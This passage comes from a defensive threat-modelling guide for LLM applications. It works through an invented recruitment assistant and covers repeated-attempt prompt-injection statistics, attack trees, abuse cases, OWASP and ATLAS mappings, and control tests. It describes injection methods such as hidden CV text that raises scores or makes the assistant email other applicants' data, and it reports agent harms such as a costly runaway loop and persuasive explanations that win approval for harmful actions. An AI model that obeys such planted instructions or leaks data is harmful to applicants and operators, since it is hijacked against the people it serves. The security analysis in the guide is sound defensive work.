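The success rate that a team assigns to a leaf often describes a single attempt. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The email assistant's attacker therefore had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once with 200 emails that each had a 0.5% chance. At 1% per attempt, the attacker would need only 100 attempts to reach 63%.

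*LaCache* (2026) checked the formula on an attack against a store of reusable LLM answers. If each candidate has a 0.42% chance of getting through, the formula gives about a 19% chance that at least one of 50 will, and 20,000 simulated trials came close to that figure. But the simulation drew its candidates at random from a fixed pool, so they were independent by design.

Real attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for one LLM at three numbers of tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has newer figures for 1 and 15 tries, and VentureBeat reported those for a graphical interface. The last column applies the formula to the single-try rate:

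| LLM | One try | Number of tries | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula is roughly right for a few tries but greatly overestimates the attacker's success over many. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, offers an explanation. Each request has its own hidden chance of success, and an average mixes requests that nearly always work with others that almost never do. If 10% of scenarios give the attacker a 47% chance per try and the rest give none, the average for one try is 4.7%, as it was for Opus 4.5, but even 100 tries would succeed in only 10% of scenarios. A team therefore can't work out the effect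 of persistence from the single-try rate, because 4.7% is compatible with anything from 10% to 99% after 100 tries.

Whether the attacker varies the prompt or repeats it also matters. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, different prompts behaved almost independently, and the small model obeyed within three tries 86.1% of the time. Within ten tries, it obeyed 99.6% of the time when the prompts varied and 93.6% of the time when the same prompt was repeated.

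Published attack success rates may count tries differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examined two attack methods, one that asked for a single answer per request and one that could rephrase the request for up to 25 rounds. It then reran both with a limit of five candidate answers. A team comparing two controls should also allow the same number of tries against each, because a control tested with one try will look better than an equally effective one tested with ten.

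Some controls mainly make an attack slower. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a prompt injection challenge, counted how many submissions each successful team needed before its first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a second LLM acting as judge, so a defender using the judge had almost six times as many failed attempts to notice. These averages are rough because the spread around each was larger than the average, and they exclude teams that never succeeded.

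### Replacing guesses with measurements

A red team can replace some of the grades on the leaves with measurements. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) reports a test of 50 hostile prompts, each run three times against a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b that read customer emails in a test environment. Two reviewers judged the answers. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and placed emails between clear markers. The researchers lowered the likelihood from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale, which, with an impact of 5, reduced the risk score from 20 to 10.

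The measured 15% success rate is more convincing than the likelihood score of 2, because the scale defines likelihood by the expertise and tools an attacker needs and gives no way to convert a success rate into a score. That rate is also for a single try. If tries were independent, an attacker making ten would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, which was the chatbot's original success rate.

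A team can avoid this by agreeing on the conversion before the test. The invented company rates a residual success rate below 5% as low, above 50% as high, and anything between as moderate. It measures the rate at the number of tries an attacker could realistically make. It also defines success as something a program can check, which leaves little room for disagreement. For example, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* counted an attack as successful when the model wrote the injected tool call with the attacker's text in it.

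The invented team then writes 30 hostile CVs and submits each ten times to a test copy of the assistant. The attack succeeds in 18 of the 300 runs, or 6%, but all 18 successes come from four CVs, one of which worked nine times out of ten. An attacker who had practised on the same LLM elsewhere would upload that CV, so the team rates the leaf as high. *The Great Pretender* proposes measuring this kind of reliability by counting an attack as successful only if every repeated try works.

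Small tests leave wide margins of error. With 24 runs for each combination of attack and guardrail, the margin in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* was about 20 percentage points either way. Even a result of zero leaves some uncertainty. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic measured no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but this is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to scenarios like the ones tested.

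Published attack success rates depend heavily on the test, so borrowing one is risky. On the benchmark in the table above, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding environment with an adaptive attacker, the rate was 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for indirect ones. A hostile CV is an indirect attack, so a team that gave that leaf the direct rate would be using a number about 75 times too low. Neither rate is the probability of a breach in a real application.

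The measured benefits of controls vary just as much. Du and colleagues' system checks each tool call against limits taken from the user's request, such as the permitted email recipients, and from past runs of similar tasks. It cut the success rate of indirect injections from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, and to at most 1.4% on the others. They used a newer LLM on the hardest benchmark, so the difference between benchmarks reflects both the tests and the models.

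The invented team can test many exits without statistics. To test whether the email tool will write to a stranger, the team can skip the LLM and send the tool call directly to the surrounding code, which either runs it or refuses. The team can then use repeated runs for the leaves that depend on the LLM.

Other leaves, such as a stolen password, are hard to test in advance. Nicoletti and colleagues estimate the likelihood of these steps from the attack campaigns recorded in ATT&CK. For each tactic, they calculate each technique's share of the recorded uses, and they allow a range instead of a single number where the evidence is thin. The shares can help a team rank techniques by how often attackers use them, but they aren't success rates, because ATT&CK doesn't record how often a technique fails. They also leave out campaigns that were never made public.

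### The recruitment assistant before and after one control

The invented company scores its data theft tree for a fraudster who can upload a CV and copy published tricks but has little other skill. The company is considering the one-way switch as a control, which closes all four exits once the LLM has read a CV.

| Leaf | Capability fit | Residual success before | Likelihood before | Residual success after | Likelihood after |
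|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Instructions in a CV | High | High | High | High | High |
| 1b Instructions in a job description | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 2a Email | Moderate | High | High | Low | Low |
| 2b Calendar invitation | Moderate | High | High | Low | Low |
| 2c Image address | Moderate | High | High | Low | Low |
| 2d Link address | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
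| 3a Flaw in the careers page | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low |
| 3b Stolen HR password | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 3c Leak at the provider | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Before the switch, both objectives in branch A have a high likelihood, so the theft is highly likely. The impact is also high, which gives a risk of 9. The switch reduces the likelihood of the second objective to low, which also lowers the likelihood of branch A. Branch B still contains the stolen HR password, which is rated moderate. The attacker needs only one of the two branches, so the root takes the higher likelihood, moderate, and the risk falls to 6.

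A cheaper control, writing emails from a fixed template, would close only leaf 2a and leave the score at 9. Counting the tree's 11 paths, each rated by its hardest step, shows what that score hides:

| Controls | High paths | Moderate paths | Low paths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Email template | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| One-way switch | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 |

The template doesn't change the score, but it is a sensible first step if the team then closes the other exits.

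The comparison changes if the fraudster is moderately skilled. The capability fit for the stolen password then rises to high, as does that leaf's likelihood, so the risk is 9 with or without the switch. The team would then have to protect the HR account as well, for example by accepting its logins only from the application's own server. If that made a stolen password nearly useless, the two controls together would reduce the risk to 3 for the unskilled fraudster and 6 for the moderately skilled one.

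## Abuse cases and catalogues of them

Abuse cases cover harm that people can cause through an application's intended use, such as a recruiter telling the invented recruitment assistant to mark down older applicants. Every path in the assistant's attack tree for data theft needs hostile instructions, a software flaw, a stolen password or a leak, but the recruiter needs none of these because the assistant is meant to take requests from recruiters. Abuse cases are written in language that the head of recruitment can understand and correct.

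### From abuse cases to misuse cases

Software designers often write use cases, which describe how someone uses a system to do something, such as withdraw money from a cash machine. In 1999, McDermott and Fox's *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* adapted the idea to security. It defined an abuse case as a complete interaction that harms the system, one of its users or anyone else with a stake in it. The interaction is complete only when the harm has happened, so someone who obtains a secret key hasn't finished an abuse case until they do harm with it, such as by posting it on a public website.

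McDermott and Fox's example was an online laboratory where students practised computer attacks. They defined a separate role, "Malicious Student", for students who might copy each other's work, and described the outside attackers in detail. A "Script Kiddie" spends about 24 hours on a target and uses other people's tools. A "Nazgul", named after the ringwraiths in Tolkien, has superior skills, an organisation's backing and up to 90 days. These details help a team judge whether a control is strong enough. For example, McDermott and Fox suggest that a 40-bit encryption key might be enough against the Script Kiddie but not against the Nazgul.

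A year later, the Norwegian researchers Sindre and Opdahl proposed a similar idea, the misuse case. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, they recommend listing the normal uses first and then looking for ways those uses could cause harm, since many threats need little more than a system's ordinary functions. If this shows that misuse of a useful but inessential feature would be expensive to prevent, dropping the feature may be the cheapest choice. The invented assistant's freely written interview emails are a good candidate for removal.

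People use "abuse case" and "misuse case" inconsistently. Van Deursen and Cannegieter use "abuse case" only for outsiders and "misuse case" only for legitimate users, and note that neither term is in common use. Scenario Plus' *Misuse Cases* extends the method to failures that involve no human agent. The invented company uses "abuse case" for outsiders, insiders and accidents.

### A template

OWASP's *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* describes a workshop for building the list and suggests four hours as a starting point. Business staff explain each feature and security testers propose attacks on it. Developers then comment on possible countermeasures, and risk staff adjust the ratings. The team enters each case in a spreadsheet with an identifier, the feature, a rating, a countermeasure and a decision to address the risk or accept it. Anyone who accepts a risk has to explain why. Developers can put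 the identifier in a comment beside the code that handles the case, to show later colleagues why it is there.

The spreadsheet has no column for who the attacker is or for signs that the abuse is under way. McDermott and Fox describe the attacker more fully, and Sindre and Opdahl include a field for ways of preventing or detecting the misuse. Combining the three gives seven fields:

| Field | What to write |
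|---|---|
| Actor | Who does it, with what skills, time and aim, or "nobody" for an accident |
| Legitimate feature used | The feature, as it appears in the baseline record |
| Steps | What happens, ending with the harm and using no more access than necessary |
| Harm | Who loses what, in words they would use themselves |
| Warning signs | What staff, applicants or the logs would show |
| Control | What prevents the abuse or limits the damage |
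| Test | How to find out whether the control works |

McDermott and Fox ask for the least access needed for the abuse, because anyone with total control of a machine can do any harm. A team therefore learns little about the application from a case that starts with a stolen administrator password. Sindre and Opdahl's template is much longer, with fields for triggers, assumptions and business rules, but they accept a name and a brief description at first. A team can start the same way and fill in the other fields for the cases it keeps.

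### Three questions for each intended use

The quickest way to start is to write down a normal use and insert "no" or "not" wherever it fits. The *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* quotes this method from OWASP's Open SAMM, a model for improving software security. For example, "a recruiter asks about a candidate" becomes "someone who is not a recruiter asks about a candidate" and "a recruiter asks about someone who is not a candidate", which covers a recruiter who looks up an ex-partner.

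This produces rule-breaking but few motives and no quantities, so the invented company also asks three questions about each use:

| Intended use | Who gains from bending it? | What happens at a hundred times the volume? | What happens with no bad intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant uploads a CV | An applicant who hides instructions in it | One person sends 100 versions under different names and sees which gets an interview | An applicant uploads someone else's CV by mistake |
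| A recruiter asks for an assessment | A recruiter who wants to screen out older people | The assistant repeats the assessment in a loop and runs up a bill | A recruiter's wording lowers the scores of people with career breaks |
| The assistant writes a score | An employee who wants a friend hired | One wrong rule distorts the scores for every post | The score goes to another applicant with the same name |
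| The assistant emails a candidate | A competitor who wants other candidates' names | Spam filters start to block the recruitment address, and real invitations go unread | The email gives the wrong date |

Asking about volume reveals abuses that look harmless one request at a time. In a briefing on automated abuse of websites, OWASP (2015) gave examples such as fake accounts, comment spam and scraping (copying a site's content in bulk). Most such problems did not appear in any of the usual top-ten lists. Site owners often didn't record them as breaches, or reported them as denial of service because the traffic had slowed the site.

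The accounting agent that Mandiant described shows why call volume matters even without an attacker. It got stuck in a loop and made 15,000 calls, which cost roughly $50,000. The average of about $3.30 per call might be a fair price for one accounting task, but the agent was making more than four calls a second. A limit of 500 calls an hour would have stopped it after about $1,700. The team could have based such a limit on the agent's normal workload, without predicting why it might loop.

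### What a technique list leaves out

Fraud by real users is easy to miss in a technique-by-technique review because the fraudster may not attack anything. Security specialists call this business logic abuse, which means exploiting an application's rules instead of a technical flaw. SecurityBrief UK quotes engineer Silvia Pravida, who joined an OWASP project on the subject because payment card industry rules require companies to stop such abuse, but no standard list of these attacks existed.

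Harmful requests are similar. A dishonest recruiter could ask the example assistant to email applicants about a refundable "training deposit", payable to the recruiter's own account. The message would come from the company's real address, and the LLM might not flag the request as unusual. The recruiter uses no injection, and the email tool works as designed.

Cyera, a data security vendor, searched more than 7,200 publicly reported AI incidents for damage by agents. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 344 verified cases between September 2023 and May 2026, of which 188, or 55%, involved no outside attacker. That percentage applies only to cases in which an agent did the damage, not to all AI incidents. Still, it is a good reason to ask the third question about every tool that an agent can use.

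According to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), the most pressing problems are rarely new, AI-specific attacks such as model theft. The invented company's cases fit this pattern, since two of the four below involve no attack on the LLM.

### Four entries for the invented recruitment assistant

| RA-1 | An applicant hides text in a CV to raise a score |
|---|---|
| Actor | An applicant who wants an interview, has little technical skill and copies a trick from the web |
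| Legitimate feature used | CV upload |
| Steps | The applicant adds white text telling the assistant to give full marks. The assistant reads it, writes a high score and books an interview |
| Harm | A better candidate loses the interview |
| Warning signs | The file contains text that nobody can see on the page, or the score is much higher than a recruiter would give |
| Control | Software passes on only the visible text, and a recruiter reads each CV before the assistant books an interview |
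| Test | Score the same CV ten times with the hidden text and ten times without it, and compare |

The one-way switch that reduced the risk of data theft would not help here. Removing hidden text helps only partly, because an applicant can put the same instruction in a visible footnote, so the recruiter's check matters more.

| RA-2 | A recruiter filters on a protected trait |
|---|---|
| Actor | A recruiter with a valid account who wants a young team |
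| Legitimate feature used | Requests for an assessment |
| Steps | The recruiter asks the assistant to favour people who graduated after 2015. The assistant lowers the other scores and invites only younger candidates |
| Harm | Older applicants lose a fair chance of a job, and the company may face legal claims |
| Warning signs | Requests mention age, sex, nationality or graduation dates, or the shortlist is much younger than the applicants as a whole |
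| Control | Recruiters choose a post from a menu and cannot add criteria; someone outside the recruitment team reviews the logs |
| Test | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in dates, and try to add a forbidden criterion |

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as age, sex or ethnicity, that employers may not legally use to reject people. A filter for the word "age" would miss this request because the graduation year stands in for age. The second warning sign is also hard to check unless the company holds applicants' ages separately from their CVs. Recruiters could discriminate without the assistant, but using it lets them do so across hundreds of applicants in seconds. It also leaves their written request in the logs.

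| RA-3 | A competitor harvests applicant data through interview emails |
|---|---|
| Actor | A rival employer with a few hours to spare, looking for good people to approach |
| Legitimate feature used | Interview emails |
| Steps | The competitor applies under an invented name. The CV asks for an introduction to the other people on the shortlist, and the assistant adds their names and employers to the interview email. The competitor repeats this for each new post |
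| Harm | Strangers contact applicants, whose current employers may learn that they are looking for a job |
| Warning signs | An email names more than one candidate, or several applications share a phone number |
| Control | Code writes each email from a fixed template, and the assistant uses a separate session for each CV |
| Test | Add two invented applicants to the shortlist and search every outgoing email for their names |

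The attack tree already contains this route, but the abuse case adds a motive and a quantity. A competitor may need only five names per post, so an alarm for bulk exports would not go off.

| RA-4 | The assistant mixes up two applicants with the same name |
|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody; the LLM makes a mistake |
| Legitimate feature used | Writing scores and sending invitations |
| Steps | Two people called Maria Silva apply for the same post. The assistant copies the wrong applicant number and writes one person's low score to the other's record |
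| Harm | The stronger candidate gets no interview and never learns why |
| Warning signs | One record receives two scores and the other receives none |
| Control | Code takes the applicant number from the uploaded file and refuses to change any other record |
| Test | Submit two invented applicants with the same name 50 times and check both records |

Hostile CVs would never reveal this fault, because the test needs two honest applicants.

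### One catalogue for several applications

Without a shared catalogue, an organisation with thirty LLM applications would write RA-1 thirty times in slightly different words. Sindre and Opdahl were already planning a library of reusable misuse cases. The *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* recommends collecting attacks and countermeasures in one place after each project to speed up later workshops, though it gives no figures on the time saved.

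The catalogue needs a rule for deciding which common entries apply to an application, and the rule should depend on facts in the baseline record. Suppose the invented company also ran an opening-hours chatbot and an email assistant like those compared earlier:

| Common entry | Applies if the application... | Recruitment assistant | Chatbot | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants instructions in a document or message | reads text from people other than its user | Yes | No | Yes |
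| An insider ranks people on a protected trait | scores, ranks or selects people | Yes | No | No |
| An outsider collects personal data through messages | can read personal data and send messages outside | Yes | No | Yes |
| The application confuses two people with the same name | acts on a named person's record or address | Yes | No | Yes |
| A loop runs up a large bill | makes several paid calls without approval | Yes | No | Yes |
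| Someone gets offensive or false text published in the company's name | produces text that outsiders read | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot's team has one entry to consider and the email assistant's team has five. Each team still has to write its own steps, control and test. For the email assistant, the fourth entry might mean sending a contract to the wrong Maria Silva.

Each application should also have its own threat ratings. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) argues that public lists give practitioners no direct way to analyse their own risks. The paper rates the threats on an early OWASP list separately for developers who fine-tune a model, developers who call someone else's model, and end users. A rating copied from another application would hide such differences.

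Teams will also find cases that no other team has, such as an applicant who pads a CV with phrases from the job description. These stay in the application's list until a second application needs them. One named person, probably in the security team, should own the shared entries and have the authority to merge duplicates and reject vague proposals. The owner of each application decides whether to address or accept each case that applies to it.

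The company can retire a common entry once no application meets its condition, but not merely because a control has succeeded. Sindre and Opdahl describe a team that chooses a cheap, weak defence because an attack seems unlikely, and then someone publishes instructions for the attack. If the team kept the misuse case, it can raise its risk rating and follow the links to the parts of the design that need review. A retired entry should keep its identifier so that nobody gives the same number to a different case, and it should record the date and reason for its retirement.

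### Public lists as starting points

A new catalogue can draw on three OWASP lists. OWASP (2026) released its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 came out in December 2025, when Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) also announced a minor update to the older agentic threats guide. Tech Jacks Solutions counts 15 threats in that guide, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and resource overload. The guide also has a reference architecture, mitigation strategies and example threat models.

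The first list treats the LLM as a component of an application, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), while the agentic list covers LLMs that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The invented recruitment assistant is an agent, so its team needs both. Here are the closest matches for its four cases and the accounting agent's loop:

| Case | LLM Top 10, 2026 | Agentic Top 10, 2026 |
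|---|---|---|
| RA-1 Hidden text in a CV | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| RA-2 Filtering on a protected trait | None | None |
| RA-3 Harvesting through emails | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | ASI02 Tool Misuse |
| RA-4 Two applicants with the same name | LLM07 Misinformation, LLM03 Excessive Agency | None that fits well |
| Runaway cost | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | None that fits well |

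The lists can also suggest cases that the three questions missed. ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers confident explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. In the invented example, recruiters could approve a poor shortlist because the assistant's explanation is convincing, which would weaken the human check in RA-1.

The evidence behind the LLM list has improved because OWASP, for the first time, compared its vote among practitioners with records of real incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers could sort 6,639 of them. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

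The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and finished seventh overall. A team whose agent acts on its own conclusions, as in RA-4, should probably give it more attention than that rank suggests. The incident data may undercount abuse by authorised people, because a vulnerability database records software flaws and a recruiter, for example, can use a system to discriminate without exploiting a flaw.

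In announcing the agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for only six of the ten risks, although they say that the risks are not theoretical. These incidents include EchoLeak for ASI01 and an attack on Gemini's memory for ASI06. The announcement names none for insecure messages between agents or for cascading failures, so a team with a single agent can reasonably leave those two until later.

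Risk numbers from these lists need the edition year, because LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' table still links tool misuse to LLM06 in the 2025 sense, so a team that copied the reference today would file the threat under Unbounded Consumption. Invicti notes that the new edition has an appendix linking each risk to specific versions of nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, which makes it easier to match abuse cases with rows in a technique walk.

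### Endless, vague and copied entries

A list of abuse cases can grow indefinitely. *LLM Attack Vector Checklist for Threat Modeling* (Mr-Akuma, 2026) has entries numbered past 440, each with a question to ask about the application. At five minutes each, they would take more than 36 hours. Mr-Akuma advises using the checklist as a backlog and starting where untrusted input, sensitive data, tool permissions, memory and human approval meet. Several entries still overlap. For example, hidden text in a CV could fall under instructions in retrieved documents, injection through metadata, or retrieval of hidden document content.

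McDermott and Fox say that lists of abuse cases get too long when they include unlikely cases or too much detail, such as separate entries for two password thefts that differ only in the command program the thief uses. They advise caution about dropping a case as unlikely, so merging cases is the safer way to shorten a list. The invented company merges two entries that share an actor, a feature and a control, because keeping them separate would not change what anyone does.

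Vague entries are a different problem. In *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, Dashti and Radomirović (2018) call a misuse case an "orphan" if it doesn't build on any function of the system. Their example is a political party's website that refuses to register the same email address twice. Command injection and kidnapping the administrator threaten the site, but they threaten almost any other site too. Looking at the registration feature reveals that someone can enter a public figure's address and learn from the error message whether that person has an account.

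The obvious fix is to email the address in either case, so that the person filling in the form learns nothing. But an attacker could then use the form to flood strangers with emails, so the site also has to limit the number of messages per address. A generic entry would not have revealed either problem.

The abuse case "An attacker uses prompt injection; control: guardrails" could apply to almost any LLM application. A reviewer can catch such cases by pasting them into another application's threat model and checking whether they fit equally well there. Some of the sample cases in the *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* would fail this check. According to its introduction, "defend against attacks from the OWASP Top 10" is too generic to help developers, but its examples restate OWASP's 2017 list for web applications in the form "As an attacker, I...".

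Dashti and Radomirović would leave code-level attacks out of misuse cases. That works for a team that also does a technique walk, which covers many of those attacks, but a team that relies on abuse cases alone would miss them. The evidence for their rule is limited. They report that their students stopped naming random attacks once every misuse case had to include a real function of the system, but they leave a proper evaluation to future work.

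Copying is the hardest fault to spot, because a copied entry can be specific and well written but wrong for the application. RA-4 would look fine in the email assistant's threat model, although that application has no applicant numbers for the control to check. One clue, from Dashti and Radomirović, is that a decision is probably trivial if nobody had to discuss it with the people affected. For RA-2, someone has to ask the recruiters whether they can work without free-text criteria, and they may well object.

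## Combining the three methods into one record with controls and tests

The invented company now has four abuse cases, a set of attack trees and ten entries from its technique walk, and some of them describe the same attack. Abuse case RA-3, path 1 in the data theft tree and the AML.T0086 entry all concern a hostile CV that makes the recruitment assistant email other applicants' details to a stranger. If a developer fixes the email tool and updates only one of the three documents, the other two will be out of date. A combined record puts everything the team knows about an attack in one row, next to the control against it and the test of that control.

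### The order of work

The company did its technique walk first because the ATLAS list was ready to use. A team starting from scratch would do better to begin with abuse cases and impact ratings. These show which harms matter, and people outside the security team can contribute to them. Each serious harm then becomes the root of an attack tree.

The ratings also show gaps in the abuse cases. The company rated its recruitment email address, scoring criteria and tool credentials "high" for at least one kind of damage, but none of its four abuse cases ends with damage to any of them. It needs more attack tree roots, such as "applicants receive a fraudulent message from the company's own address".

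The attack paths come from the attack trees, although some harms hardly need a tree. In RA-2, for example, a recruiter types one unfair request, so the path has a single step.

The technique walk comes after the trees so that it can reveal missing branches. A team that starts with ATLAS tends to build its trees from the list, so the walk can no longer reveal what they lack. *MATRA* has the analyst consult ATLAS and other catalogues while building the trees, which is quicker but loses this independent check.

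The team checks the tree by looking for a leaf that matches each technique it has not ruled out. The invented data theft tree has no leaf for two of them. Under AML.T0110, an attacker uses a stolen developer account to add a hidden copy address to the email tool. Under AML.T0010.001, a malicious software package reads the tools' passwords. Neither attack needs a hostile CV, so the team adds them to branch B as leaves 3d and 3e.

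The one-way switch and the protected HR account had together reduced the risk to 3 for an unskilled fraudster and 6 for a moderately skilled one. Leaf 3e, the malicious package, raises these scores to 6 and 9. Nobody at the company yet knows what would stop such a package, so the team has to assume that nothing would. Compromising a package takes a lot of skill, but under MATRA's tables the leaf is still moderately likely for the unskilled fraudster and highly likely for the moderately skilled one. If the team had left the walk's findings in a separate table, managers would still be reading the lower scores.

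The walk can't replace the abuse cases, because a comparison table in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) marks ATLAS as not covering content safety (harmful output). *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems and concluded that none covered the majority of any category of threat. The scores are rough, since an LLM helped to draft the list of threats and only one certified specialist reviewed it, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single catalogue.

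### Ten fields for each threat

Each row of the combined record covers one threat. It has an identifier, the abuse case, the path through the tree, the ATLAS technique, the control, the test, the latest result, the residual risk (the risk left once the control is in place), an owner and a date. These are five rows from the invented company's record on 16 November 2026, with the first five fields in one table and the rest in another:

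| ID | Abuse case | Tree path | ATLAS technique | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | RA-1: hidden text in a CV raises a score | False scores: hostile CV, then a score the recruiter trusts | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053 | A recruiter reads the CV before the assistant can book an interview |
| T-2 | RA-2: a recruiter filters on age | Unfair shortlist: one step | None | Recruiters choose a post from a menu and cannot add criteria |
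| T-3 | RA-3: a competitor collects applicants' details | Data theft: 1a, 2a | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0086 | Code writes each email from a fixed template |
| T-4 | RA-4: two applicants have the same name | Wrong record: a or b, then c and d | None | Code takes the applicant number from the uploaded file |
| T-5 | None | Data theft: 3e | AML.T0010.001 | None confirmed |

| ID | Test and pass threshold | Latest result | Residual risk | Owner | Date |
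|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Submit 30 hostile CVs ten times each; no booking may go through without approval | Pass: 0 of 300 | 6 | Head of recruitment | 10 November |
| T-2 | Send 20 requests with a forbidden criterion; the application must refuse all of them | Fail: accepted 20 of 20 | 9 | HR director | 12 November |
| T-3 | Send 12 free-text messages straight to the email tool; it must refuse all of them | Pass: refused 12 of 12 | 3 | Internal tools lead | 12 November |
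| T-4 | Send 50 scores with the wrong applicant number; the code must refuse all of them | Pass: refused 50 of 50 | 3 | Internal tools lead | 13 November |
| T-5 | Try to install a package version that nobody has approved; the build must stop | Not run | 9 | Internal tools lead | Due 20 November |

T-1 passed its test but still has a residual risk of 6. Anyone can hide text in a CV, and MATRA's tables give such an easy attack at least a moderate likelihood, however good the control is. With a high impact, the lowest possible risk is 6. Somebody will have to accept that risk or stop using the assistant for scoring.

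The score of 3 for T-3, by contrast, can make the risk of data theft look too low, because it covers only the email route. The calendar, image and link exits are still open, and the data theft tree still scores 9. Managers should therefore see the score at the root of each tree as well as the scores in the rows.

### Duplicates and conflicts

The team merges entries if one control would stop all of them and one test would check that control. RA-3, path 1 and the AML.T0086 entry for the email tool meet this condition, so they become T-3. Path 2, which uses a calendar invitation, starts with the same hostile CV but needs its own row because the email template would not stop it. One technique can appear in several rows, as AML.T0051.001 does in T-1 and T-3.

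When two methods conflict, the team has usually missed a fact about the application while using one of them. Suppose the false scores tree has a leaf reading "a CV from last week still affects today's scores", but during the technique walk the team marked the memory variant of AML.T0080 as "not reachable" because the assistant keeps no memory between sessions. The team checks the baseline record and the logs, and finds that some recruiters leave one session open for weeks. The verdict on memory is correct, and so is the leaf, which belongs under the thread variant. Starting a new session for each CV would fix the problem.

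If the evidence had supported the walk, the team would have kept the leaf, marked it as blocked, and cited the baseline record entry that blocks it. The row stays open until someone checks.

Schechter, Ballard and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, offer a grid for deciding which disagreements to look at first. One side of the grid asks whether a threat could happen in this system, and the other asks whether it has happened anywhere:

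| | Could not happen here | Could happen here |
|---|---|---|
| **Has not happened** | Low priority | Medium priority; consider the impact carefully |
| **Has happened** | Medium priority; check that the existing controls are as described | High priority |

A technique marked "not reachable" that attackers already use elsewhere falls in the bottom left cell, so someone should check the reason for the verdict.

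The opposite mistake is to spend money on an unreachable threat. The leaders of one Mandiant client asked their security team for measures against model theft and training data poisoning. The application only called an outside company's LLM, so it had no model to steal or training data to poison. One real weakness Mandiant found in such work was that developers had stored chatbot conversations in the browser history, where someone could read or alter them from the user's computer. Going through the threats with a data-flow diagram would have ruled out model theft and data poisoning in minutes, though an ATLAS entry would not necessarily have led anyone to the browser history.

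### From threats to controls

ATLAS mitigations are brief, so a team may want the more detailed controls in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that US federal agencies use to secure their systems. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), connects these controls to ATLAS. For each threat, it describes the concern, lists the relevant NIST controls, notes the residual risk and gives a related ATLAS identifier. It divides the controls among a system's environment, AI platform, AI models and AI data. The platform includes the application software, so its controls matter most to a company that rents its LLM.

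These are four of the threats, with examples of what the controls could mean for the invented assistant:

| Threat in SAFE-AI | NIST controls for the AI platform | In the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Least privilege (AC-06), audit review (AU-06), access restrictions for change (CM-05), malicious code protection (SI-03), system monitoring (SI-04), input validation (SI-10) | Limit the HR account to one post; pass on only a CV's visible text |
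| Excessive agency | Separation of duties (AC-05), least privilege (AC-06), least functionality (CM-07) | Remove the guest field from the calendar tool; let a separate program send emails |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Information flow enforcement (AC-04), data sanitisation (AC-04-25), least privilege (AC-06) and six others | Write emails from a fixed template; show answers as plain text |
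| Supply chain infiltration of AI tools | Supply chain controls (SR-03), provenance (SR-04), acquisition methods (SR-05), component authenticity (SR-11) | Install only approved versions of packages |

The report lists 100 NIST controls, and a team can't treat them all as equally urgent. The attack tree helps the team choose between them. Input validation would make a hostile CV a little less likely to work, but closing all four exits would block every path through the assistant, so the company should fund that first.

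Kressel and colleagues worked from the ATLAS catalogue of early 2025. Their copy has no entry for AML.T0070, AML.T0080 or AML.T0086, and it still lists AML.T0053 as "LLM Plugin Compromise". The invented team has to match newer techniques by hand, for example by treating AML.T0086 as sensitive information disclosure. Their report also leaves fairness out of its scope. Its entry on AI bias concerns skewed data and models, so it is of little use for T-2, in which a recruiter deliberately asks for an unfair result.

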